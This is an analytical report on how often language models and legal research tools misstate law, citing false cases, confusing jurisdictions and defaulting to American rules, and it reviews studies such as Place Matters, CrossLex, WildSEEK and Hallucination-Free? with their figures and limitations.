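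The earliest group had only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35% accuracy means six correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied much less, from 65% in the earliest period to 75% in the latest. But both models were less accurate in the earliest period than in the latest, and missing documents cannot be the reason, since the answer was in the text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had trained mostly on modern legal writing, with little exposure to older vocabulary and citation styles. That would still be a different kind of effect of uneven data. A model could perform poorly on an 1850 opinion because its training data included too few similar opinions, even if that opinion appeared many times.

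The models' mistakes about judges suggest that abundant data can also cause errors. Llama 2 too often named Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, as the author of Supreme Court opinions. PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean, who is better known for his dissents, including one in the *Dred Scott* case on slavery, than for his majority opinions. The models may name these judges wrongly because people have written so much about them.

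### What is known about newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the fourteen tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on AI for people without lawyers, still quotes the original range of 58% to 88%, but notes that models have improved "by leaps and bounds" since then.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to a repetition. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 prompts modelled on real court filings that had contained false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the volume and page.

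About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

These rates cannot be compared directly with Dahl and colleagues' 58% from 2024. Dahl and colleagues asked models about cases picked at random, whereas Liu and colleagues let the models select which cases to cite, so a model could avoid mistakes by citing only cases it could recall accurately. Liu and colleagues' count also leaves out real cases that a model described wrongly.

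GPT-3.5 relied heavily on landmark cases. Half the cases it cited had more than 500 citations from other courts, compared with a median of 105 for one version of GPT-4o. The GPT-4o versions cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 and invented far fewer cases, which suggests that they had learned more of the less famous law. The researchers did not report false citations separately by court, region or age of the case, so it is unclear where the remaining errors were concentrated.

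Demir's test also suggests much better recall. Given only a citation, the strongest models usually recognised the holding among five options, where guessing would have succeeded one time in five. But choosing from a list is easier than stating a holding without any options, as the models had to do in 2024.

However, Demir's questions cannot show whether obscure cases still cause more errors, because the test could include only cases that a later court had cited.

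Error rates have therefore almost certainly fallen since 2024, but nobody seems to have measured whether the gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts has closed. Dahl and colleagues published their questions and answers, so others could repeat the experiment. A repeat would be more informative if it reported refusals separately from correct answers and set aside the question about which court decided a case. It could also sample unpublished decisions, which the original left out.

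## The same legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Comparing a model's accuracy on two countries' laws is harder than comparing its accuracy on two American courts. One country may regulate evictions in a short act and another in a long code that also covers sales and inheritance, so asking the same number of questions about each country's statutes may not give a fair comparison. *Place Matters* avoids this problem with functionalism, the leading method in comparative law. Functionalists start from a practical problem, such as a landlord who keeps a tenant's deposit, and compare how different legal systems solve it. A researcher can then pose the same problem for each place and compare how often a model misstates the solution.

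### From a Reddit post to a checked answer

The researchers chose 100 requests for help from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, split evenly among housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as a sentence or two of facts followed by a question, and removed words that gave away the country, such as "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. In one problem, a tenant had been waiting 45 days to get a deposit back and wanted to know how long the landlord could keep it.

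The researchers then set every problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and gave each version to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind popular chatbots in late 2024. Each prompt included the city, so it was clear which country's law applied. The researchers asked for either an answer with the exact provision that supported it and a summary of that provision, or a statement that no law applied. They asked each question ten times and kept the most common response, which left 900 responses to check.

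Two qualified lawyers looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the models' summaries. The summary for the Los Angeles deposit problem gave the correct 21-day deadline for California landlords but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1), which the lawyers counted as a minor error. Subsection (g)(1) seems to have been the right citation until an amendment took effect in January 2025, so a few of these errors may reflect changes in the law after the models answered.

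One major error came in response to a question about what happens in Sydney when a defendant flees before the final court date. The model cited a section of a New South Wales act as letting the court issue an arrest warrant, but that section deals with offenders who want to challenge the cancellation of their parole.

The lawyers did not grade the legal advice itself. The response to the Los Angeles tenant, for example, counted as an error even though it gave the right deadline. A model could also summarise a provision accurately and miss a more important one. But in 878 of the 900 responses, the answer addressed the question and the summary supported the answer. Both lawyers labelled about a quarter of the responses, and they agreed reasonably well.

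### Error rates in the three cities

| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | "No law applies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 |

The error rate is the number of minor and major errors divided by the 300 responses for each city. For Los Angeles, this is (64 + 72) / 300 = 0.45. The rate was 0.55 for London and 0.61 for Sydney. The rates for major errors alone were 0.24 for Los Angeles, 0.37 for London and 0.46 for Sydney.

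These rates count every "no law applies" response as correct. Excluding those responses raises the rates to 136/274 = 0.50 for Los Angeles, 164/269 = 0.61 for London and 183/271 = 0.68 for Sydney, but the order of the cities stays the same.

The comparison between models changes much more, because Gemini gave 75 of the 86 "no law" responses. By the original measure, Gemini did about as well as the others, with an error rate of 0.53 compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Claude. Without the "no law" responses, Gemini's rate rises to 0.71, while GPT-4o's is 0.54 and Claude's is still 0.56.

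The gap between Los Angeles and Sydney is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between London and Sydney is less certain, and GPT-4o made slightly more errors about London than about Sydney. The researchers' statistical test treats the 300 responses for each city as independent, but they came from three models answering the same 100 questions, so the results probably look somewhat more certain than they are.

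Taking the problems from r/legaladvice may have favored Los Angeles, because most people who post there ask about American law. Removing words like "DMV" does not change the kinds of problems they describe. A problem that fits neatly under one section of a California code may not fit under any single British act. A fairer test would take a third of its problems from each country.

### The gap depends on the type of problem

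The next table shows the percentage of responses with an error for each type of problem. Each figure covers 75 responses.

| Problem | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

The headings for minor and major errors appear to be swapped in the paper's version of this breakdown. The column headed "minor" adds up to 72 for Los Angeles, which is the number of major errors in the main results. The combined percentages are unaffected.

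The models' answers on employment were no worse for Sydney than for Los Angeles. Most Australian employment law is federal, whereas each state has its own housing law. The researchers compared the two statutes that models cited most often for Sydney. Errors appeared in 39% of responses citing the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 responses citing the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act. At least 19 of those 32 must have contained a major error, because the models made only 13 minor errors on all the Sydney housing problems.

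This contrast is better evidence for the effect of scarce data than the comparison between cities, because the language and the country are the same. People across Australia write about the Fair Work Act, but the tenancy act matters mainly to the eight million people in New South Wales. *Place Matters* connects the result to Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly.

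But the two acts also differ because several other Australian states, and Ontario, have their own Residential Tenancies Act with different section numbers. A model could have been trained on plenty of text about tenancy law and still attach a section number from Victoria to a rule from New South Wales. Adding more text about every state's tenancy law might not fix this jurisdiction confusion. The lawyers could test for it by checking whether the wrong section numbers are correct for another state.

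### Does California simply have tidier law?

California's law may also be easier to cite because it is divided among fewer laws. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. More than half of the Los Angeles citations were to four codes, on family, civil, labor and criminal law. For a family dispute in London, a model might have to choose between separate acts on divorce, children and child support, passed in 1973, 1989 and 1991.

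Two results count against this explanation. The models cited more laws for London than for Sydney but made fewer errors about London. They also invented a law in only about 0.5% of responses. Their mistakes were mostly citing nonexistent sections of real statutes or misdescribing real sections. Large codes should make these mistakes more likely, because they have more sections to confuse. Still, three cities are too few to rule the explanation out. Concentrated law may also help during training, since a code that covers every divorce in the state will appear in more documents than any one of several narrower acts.

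Missing legal texts do not explain the gap well. All three governments publish their statutes online for free, and nearly 89% of the responses cited statutes or regulations, while only 1.4% cited court decisions. If scarce data caused the errors, the shortage was probably in writing about the law, such as law firms' websites, news reports and forum posts.

Population is only a rough guide to how much of that writing exists. *Place Matters* points out that California has 39 million people and New South Wales eight million, but the law that applies in London covers all of England and Wales, which have about 60 million. If population were all that mattered, London should have had the lowest error rate.

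A test of two data protection laws avoids some of these complications. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or of its Saudi counterpart, governed a given matter. The models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. Each law is a single document, so the number of codes cannot explain the difference. The Saudi law also has fewer articles than the GDPR (43 against 99), so the right one should have been easier to guess.

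Alrajeh asked every question in both English and Arabic, and the language made no consistent difference. The models' errors look more like imprecise recall of the Saudi law than confusion with the GDPR. The models never gave the GDPR's article number for a right that exists only in the GDPR, and 40% of their wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions were within three articles of the right one. However, usage limits cut the experiment to about half its planned size, and the Saudi law is newer and has changed since it was first passed. The amount of training text is still inferred here, as it is in *Place Matters*.

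Models show a similar pattern on questions unrelated to law. *ListQA* (2026) found that models did worst on factual questions about Africa and Asia, regardless of size or developer.

### Asking the same question ten times

In *Place Matters*, varying answers to the same question were also a possible warning sign of errors. For each problem, the researchers counted how many of the ten responses matched the most common one word for word. Responses that a model repeated more often were less likely to contain errors. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that every increase in repetition came with a lower error rate.

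These figures make the warning sign look more precise than it is. They appear to compare ten averages, one for each possible number of matching responses, instead of the 900 individual responses. They therefore show a clear trend but not how many errors a user would catch. The correlation was weakest, at −0.60, for GPT-4o, the most accurate model.

Word-for-word matching is crude, because "within 21 days" and "no later than 21 days" count as different responses. A method called semantic entropy first groups the responses by meaning and then calculates

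H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of responses in group k. If all ten responses give the same deadline, H is 0. If eight say 21 days and two say 14, H is about 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) explains the reasoning: a model that is uncertain tends to give answers with different meanings.

The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that such confident errors remain hard to detect, and Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated its mistakes. Outdated law is a likely source of such errors. A model that learned the old subsection number of California's deposit rule from thousands of web pages could give that number every time.

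Even so, repeating the question seems more useful than asking a model how sure it is. In Alrajeh's test, the models reported an average confidence of 0.91 for made-up citations and 0.95 for correct responses. Ten responses cost about ten times as much as one, a small expense for someone facing eviction.

### Newer models

Today's models are much better at such questions. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a functionalist design with 55 legal issues in California, China and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, and the model must say whether the contract is binding. GPT-5.6 chose the right answer to 99.6% of the questions about a single named jurisdiction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right.

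These scores probably overstate how good the best models are. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other strong models agreed on its answer and cited suitable law, which would have removed questions that confuse strong models. Citations were also much worse than answers. GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises wrong and missing citations, so a user could get the right advice and still struggle to confirm it.

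Differences between places were clearer among smaller models. Qwen3 8B, from China, was right 95% of the time about Chinese law, 90% about California and 57% about Germany. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger American model, scored between 95% and 97% on all three and did best on California. These results fit the idea that models do better on law their training text covers most, but the German questions may also have been harder for a small model.

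In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models a more realistic task: interview a simulated client in at most ten exchanges, then write a legal memo. The clients' stories came from real court decisions, 264 Chinese and 197 American. A panel of AI models scored each memo from 0 to 1 on how well it handled the facts and legal issues. GPT-5.5 came first for both countries, with 0.612 on Chinese law and 0.512 on US law. All but two of the models scored higher on Chinese law.

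These results seem to contradict the idea that models do best on American law, but the American and Chinese cases are very different. The American cases came only from federal courts, most often the Supreme Court, while the Chinese ones covered many everyday disputes. One Chinese client was an injured factory worker who had accepted 4,000 yuan (roughly $600) on leaving hospital. One American client wanted to sue a town because its police had not enforced a restraining order, a claim that failed at the Supreme Court.

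The models also had more facts to uncover in the American cases (an average of 13.5, compared with 10.9 in the Chinese cases) and more legal points to address (8.7, compared with 6.2), but the limit of ten exchanges was the same. The interviews and memos were in different languages too.

The subject of a case affected scores more than the country did. GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 on American injury and other tort cases but only 0.231 on American privacy cases. It did better on American cases than Chinese ones in tort, but worse in contract and criminal law. The overall scores therefore depend heavily on which subjects the researchers included, and are weak evidence of which country's law the models handle better.

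Exam results give a different ranking again. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on questions from public legal exams. The average scores were 82.5 for the UK, 74.0 for the United States, 65.7 for Australia and 60.2 for China. China came last, although most models had scored higher on Chinese law in *DLawBench*. Han and colleagues attribute the differences to the sources and formats of the exams. For example, the Australian questions all came from the exam for barristers in Victoria, which may be a hard exam.

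### Most legal tests are about American law

Of the 861 exam questions in *LegalScope*, 603 are American. LegalBench also deals mostly with US law. A developer can therefore improve a model's score on these tests without making it better at answering a tenant in Sydney. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a set of tests on Taiwanese law, was a response to the same problem and to the emphasis on comparing precedents in English-language tests.

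Tests of legal search tools have had a similar bias. Many of these tools use embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) reviews two earlier sets of tests for such models. One consisted entirely of contracts and privacy policies, mostly American. The other had eight parts, five of them in English. Two of those five used Indian cases and paired many questions with unrelated passages, and the other three mainly reflected American law.

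Their replacement has ten parts and 2,280 questions, of which only about a tenth are specifically American. The rest cover Singapore, Ireland, the UK, Australia, the EU and international contracts. Isaacus, the company behind it, also makes the embedding model that came first, although it beat the runner-up by only 0.3 points out of 100. The tests are public, so competitors can check the result.

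A test can cover a country without covering the legal problems people have there. The Australian part of MLEB is about tax guidance, and the UK part tests whether a model can match acts of Parliament with their official descriptions. Neither part shows whether a search tool can find the section on rental deposits in the New South Wales tenancy act.

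## Which country's law a chatbot assumes

*Place Matters* named the city in every question, so none of the errors it found came from a model guessing the wrong place. People who need help often leave the location out. A tenant who types "How long can my landlord keep my deposit?" may not think to say where the flat is. The model then has to ask, compare several countries, answer in general terms or guess.

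Jurisdiction confusion can occur when a model wrongly guesses where a problem arose, or when it has the correct location but applies a rule from somewhere else. Telling the model the location fixes only the first fault. Two experiments from 2026 make it possible to examine these faults separately.

### Sixty questions that name no country

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Chinese. They tested seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese developers.

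They ran every prompt in three ways, varying the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question. One run had no system prompt, one told the model to be helpful, direct and concise, and one told it to give only its single best answer. This produced 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 answers. An annotator fluent in both languages then labelled each answer by the country whose rules it mainly used. An answer that mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the United States.

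The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind, with all seven models combined.

| Instruction | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another country's | Several countries compared | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Be helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
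| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the answers in English used American rules and 53.3% of the answers in Chinese used China's. When they didn't have to, only about a quarter of the answers in English used American rules, and most of the others compared countries or stayed general. The answers in Chinese barely changed. In ordinary use, then, the models defaulted to China's law in Chinese more often than to American law in English, the reverse of the single-answer results.

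The developer's country mattered much less than the language of the question. Across all three instructions, the American models used US rules in 43% of their English answers but in fewer than 1% of their Chinese ones. The Chinese models used China's rules in 51% of their Chinese answers and 3% of their English ones. All seven models showed this pattern, but to different degrees. GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25% of its English answers, and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

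When pressed for a single answer in English, the Chinese models chose American rules more often (81%) than the American models (70%). The American models chose a third country in 21% of these answers, which was sometimes reasonable. For example, one prompt was about value-added tax, which the United States doesn't have. With only seven models, small differences between the two groups mean little.

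### What the labels leave out

A second annotator relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83%, so the broad pattern does not depend on one person's judgment. But the labels record only which country's law an answer used. An answer that said "In the United States, most workers are entitled to…" received the same label as one that presented American rules as if they applied everywhere. Naming the country makes an answer much less dangerous, because a reader in Leeds can see at once that it does not apply to them.

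The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of language. Companies may add hidden instructions to models accessed over the internet, and translating a prompt can add clues about the country. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One of them used the official name of a Chinese procedure for challenging government decisions, where the English version said only "administrative appeal and reconsideration". The Chinese prompts therefore gave more reason to assume China than the English prompts gave to assume the United States.

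Simplified characters give a chatbot some reason to assume mainland Chinese law, but that assumption can be wrong. A student from Shanghai who lives in Toronto also writes in simplified characters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so many of the people who write to them in Chinese presumably live elsewhere.

Wang and Suresh suggest that in the English text used for training, phrases like "income tax" appear most often alongside American institutions. The people who rated models' answers during later training may also have preferred American framing. The experiment cannot separate these causes. If the first is right, adding more German statutes in German might do little to change which country's law a model assumes when it is asked a question in English.

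### Losing a job in Munich

One of the 60 prompts was "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". Suppose an engineer in Munich who speaks little German learns that her job will end in four months. She asks a chatbot in English how to claim unemployment insurance, and it answers with American rules. It tells her to file a claim with her state after the job ends and to expect payments for up to 26 weeks.

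German law requires her to register as a jobseeker at least three months before the job ends. If she has less notice than that, she must register within three days of finding out. Someone who registers late normally loses a week of benefit. The American answer gives her no reason to contact the employment agency until the deadline has passed.

The mistake could cost her more if she had resigned. American states generally pay nothing to people who quit without good cause, whereas Germany usually withholds the benefit for twelve weeks and then starts paying. If she relied on the American answer, she might give up a valid claim. She would probably notice the error if the answer mentioned Ohio, but "your local unemployment office" sounds right in either country.

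### Real questions, with and without a web search

The 60 prompts read more like chapter titles than requests for help. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) instead tested three models on questions that people had typed into chatbots. They used a fourth model to judge whether each answer defaulted to American institutions, laws or dollar amounts when the question didn't suggest a location. Unlike Wang and Suresh, they accepted an answer if it clearly said that its rules were American or told the reader to check local ones.

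One person asked, "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The answer listed the IRS, the Department of Veterans Affairs and county assessors' offices, without saying that it applied only to the United States. About 9% of all answers failed in this way. Only 8% of the questions in the collection concerned law, and the failure rate was presumably higher among those, since a question like "Foods high in protein" has the same answer everywhere.

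When the models could search the web, the overall failure rate rose to 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate roughly doubled, from about 10% to 21%, and GPT-5.4's also rose, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from about 14% to 9%. The increases probably occurred because English searches that don't name a place return mostly American pages, but the researchers did not test this.

These rates are rough. Two people who judged a sample by hand agreed poorly on this criterion, with a kappa of 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Many of the people asking may also have been American, in which case the default served them well.

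### Mixing up rules when the place is known

CrossLex, a test by Yang and colleagues, covers Chinese, Californian and German law. Its questions name the jurisdiction, so any confusion comes from mixing up different jurisdictions' rules. The best models made almost no mistakes when a question concerned one jurisdiction. In a harder version, the questions cover all three at once.

Each item starts from a legal issue that arises in all three places, such as the 16-year-old's contract for an online membership. The researchers recorded each place's rule, the expected outcome and the supporting law. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian ratifying it. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. The researchers then varied the facts to make seven versions of each issue and left out words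 that would reveal a place.

The wrong options follow templates. Some reverse the outcome, some state a rule too broadly, some rely on the wrong legal source, and some give another place's rule. A wrong option for Germany might say that the contract stands unless the teenager cancels it. That is a fair summary of Californian law, so a model has to know where the rule applies as well as whether it exists.

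An AI model drafted the questions, and two legally trained reviewers checked every item that three other models had agreed on. The finished set has 6,149 questions in three formats. In the first, the model answers a question about one named place. In the second, it picks the correct set of three outcomes from several sets. In the third, it matches each place to an outcome from a pool.

The leading models chose the correct complete set at least 98% of the time. A model may need to know only one place's law to do this, because one wrong outcome rules out a whole set. Matching outcomes to places was far harder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last three columns show how often the model matched the right outcome to each place.

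| Model | One named place | All three matched | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 97.8 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
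| Qwen3 8B | 80.5 | 12.1 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 34.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn the rules without linking each one to the place where it applies. Llama's scores fit this conclusion well: it did well when tested on each place separately, but on the matching task it often got one or two places right and the rest wrong.

The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini are harder to interpret. A model that swaps two places' rules still gets the third place right. But if the columns all cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 must have got all three places wrong at least 42% of the time, and Gemini at least 48%. Models with near-perfect scores on single places seem unlikely to mix up all three so often. They may have misread the task or answered in a form that the scoring rejected, as happened with Czech accents in *Multi-Legal-Bench*.

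The matching scores also weight all swaps equally. In the membership example, the Chinese and German rules both depend on an adult's approval, so confusing them would mislead the teenager less than applying California's rule in Berlin. The published results don't break down errors by type of wrong option, so they don't show how often models applied another place's rule and how often they reversed the outcome.

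Scarce data is a poor explanation for these failures. Claude, Qwen3.7 Max, GLM-5.2 and Llama all did worst on China on the matching task, yet each correctly answered about 95% or more of the questions that covered only Chinese law. Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for small models. Qwen3 8B did badly on German law even when the questions covered only Germany.

### An unfamiliar phrase in an Irish court

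Courts have started to see apparent results of this confusion. In the Irish High Court's *Reddan -v- An Bord Pleanála* (2025), a man without a lawyer wanted to challenge planning permission for a golf club. His court papers described an architect's statement as "subordination to perjury". The judge did not recognise the phrase from Irish law and thought it probably came from Scotland or America. The man admitted he had found it while researching online, and the judge remarked that it had "all the hallmarks of Chat GPT, or some similar AI tool", according to the law firm William Fry's *AI in Litigation*.

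The court refused permission for the challenge because the man had not shown substantial grounds for it, so the phrase alone did not lose him the case. No one established which tool he had used, if any. Philip Lee, another Irish law firm, concludes only that an argument may lose force when it uses terms from outside local law. We also can't tell whether a chatbot misidentified the country or correctly identified the case as Irish and used a foreign term anyway.

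The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), says that chatbots' view of the law "is often based heavily on US and historic law". It lists American spelling and references to overseas cases among the signs that someone may have used AI. Neither sign would appear in an answer that applies an American rule but uses British spelling and cites no overseas cases.

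Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes, warns that most general-purpose AI tools are not trained on Irish employment or equality legislation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI is a tool, not a substitute for legal expertise*. That is probably too strong, since Irish statutes are free online. But a model could have learned the Irish statute and still apply American law when a question doesn't name a country.

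### Asking, labelling and locating

The most direct way to avoid a wrong guess is to ask where the problem arose. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, built a system that first has users select their location. A small model then decides whether the question lacks other important facts, and the system asks for any that are missing through multiple-choice questions. It then searches a legal database and writes an answer.

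In a blind comparison, 100 users rated the system's accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for GPT-4o and 3.7 and 3.8 for two commercial legal assistants. Ninety percent preferred the system. These results are weak evidence that asking about location helps, because the system also asked about other facts and looked up the law, and Yao and colleagues did not test it with the location step removed. Users without legal training also have no good way to judge accuracy, so an answer that used the wrong country's law could still have earned a 5.

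The scores on CrossLex's single-place questions are more persuasive, though indirect. Strong models usually choose the right outcome once they know the place, so asking the user one extra question could remove most of the harm from wrong guesses about location. That question has to identify the place whose law applies. Someone in London with a dispute over a flat in Spain needs Spanish law, so "Where is the flat?" is better than "Where are you?" An American tenant has to name the state and perhaps the city. Too many questions would annoy people, and Wang and Suresh point out that newcomers to a country may not know the terms they need to answer them.

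A chatbot can also state at the start of an answer which country's rules it is using. This adds a few words and helps even when the chatbot has assumed the wrong country, as long as the reader notices. The engineer in Munich would see "In the United States" and ask again, though a label in the fifth paragraph would probably do little good. Wang and Suresh recommend stating the country in any answer given before the user has named a place, but neither they nor Ceron and colleagues tested whether readers notice such a label or act on it.

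If the chatbot already has a clue to the user's location, such as an internet address or a phone's region setting, it may not need to ask which country the user means. Neither study tested this. The clue should be a better guide than language for the engineer in Munich, but it would point to the wrong country for the Londoner with the Spanish flat, and some people hide or disguise their location. It is safer for the chatbot to state its assumption, for example "I'm assuming you mean Germany", so that the user can correct it. If it uses the clue without saying so, the user has no more chance of catching a mistake than before.

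None of this helps if a model identifies the places correctly but mixes up their rules. If someone moving from California to Berlin asks about dismissal law in both places, for example, a model could swap the answers. The gap between the single-place and matching scores suggests that it may help to ask about each place in a separate conversation and then compare the answers. Developers could have the software do this automatically. Yang and colleagues did not test this remedy, and the single-place questions may be easier for other reasons.

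The researchers did test two other approaches. Searching the correct jurisdiction's laws and giving the model the results improved its choice of answer in some settings, but did little for a score that also counted citations. Training small models on part of CrossLex improved their citations much more. However, the researchers only kept versions of the same facts from appearing in both the training and test sets. The same legal issues could appear in both, so a model could probably have learned which statute goes with each of the 55 issues. A fairer test would use legal issues, or a fourth country, absent from the training data.

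## Legal research tools that look up their sources

Retrieval lets a tool look up obscure cases, so it should prevent many of the errors that Dahl and colleagues found when chatbots answered from memory. In early 2024 Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these legal database companies' tools in 2024 and reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that the tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions.

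### What counted as a hallucination

The researchers checked whether each response was correct and whether its sources supported it. Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, and a tool correctly answers yes. The answer is grounded if the tool cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right. It is misgrounded if the tool cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if the tool cites nothing.

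Each response then went into one of three categories:

- Accurate responses were correct and grounded.
- Incomplete responses were refusals, irrelevant answers, or correct answers that cited nothing for their main claims.
- Hallucinated responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support them.

An answer that covered only part of the question still counted as correct if everything in it was true. A case from the wrong jurisdiction counted as misgrounded, even if the tool summarised it accurately.

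LexisNexis used "hallucination-free" to mean only that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real but obscure opinion that someone else had written for a federal court in Virginia.

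### Results on 202 questions

Of the 202 questions, 80 were about general legal research, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. One question that depended on jurisdiction asked whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to help with an employee's commuting difficulties. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not later keep only the ones the tools got wrong.

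| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

GPT-4, which answered the same questions without searching, hallucinated in a little over 40% of its responses. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much retrieval helped. Access to one of the largest legal databases in the world seems to have removed only about a quarter of the hallucinations. The true reduction may be even smaller, because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless it had to, which probably led it to make more errors.

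The table also counts incomplete responses in each total, which makes tools that often failed to answer look more reliable. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and roughly half of Practical Law's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

A legal research tool can give many incomplete responses when its collection is too small, as Practical Law did. Practical Law searches about 90,000 guides, checklists and other resources written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, but not cases or statutes. When it lacked a suitable document, it usually declined to answer, which is frustrating for a lawyer but much safer than inventing a rule.

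Questions about a particular place or time produced only slightly more hallucinations than general ones. The tools also did badly on bar exam questions, which cover mainstream American law that should be easy for them to find.

### The argument over Practical Law

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and left out Westlaw's research tool. Critics called this unfair because Ask Practical Law AI, unlike Lexis+ AI, could not search primary law. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the researchers had asked Thomson Reuters for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. The company replied that Practical Law was not intended for primary law research.

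One of the study's questions was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She did not dissent, but Practical Law gave a false reason. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at the law firm Jackson Walker, put the question to Westlaw's tool, and it corrected the question's false premise.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they added it on May 30, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024). The critics were right that it was the proper comparison for Lexis+ AI. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Practical Law, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

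LexisNexis also disputed its results. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes the company as saying that the researchers had not contacted it, its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and it had released an improved version in late April. The company still advertised its lead over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

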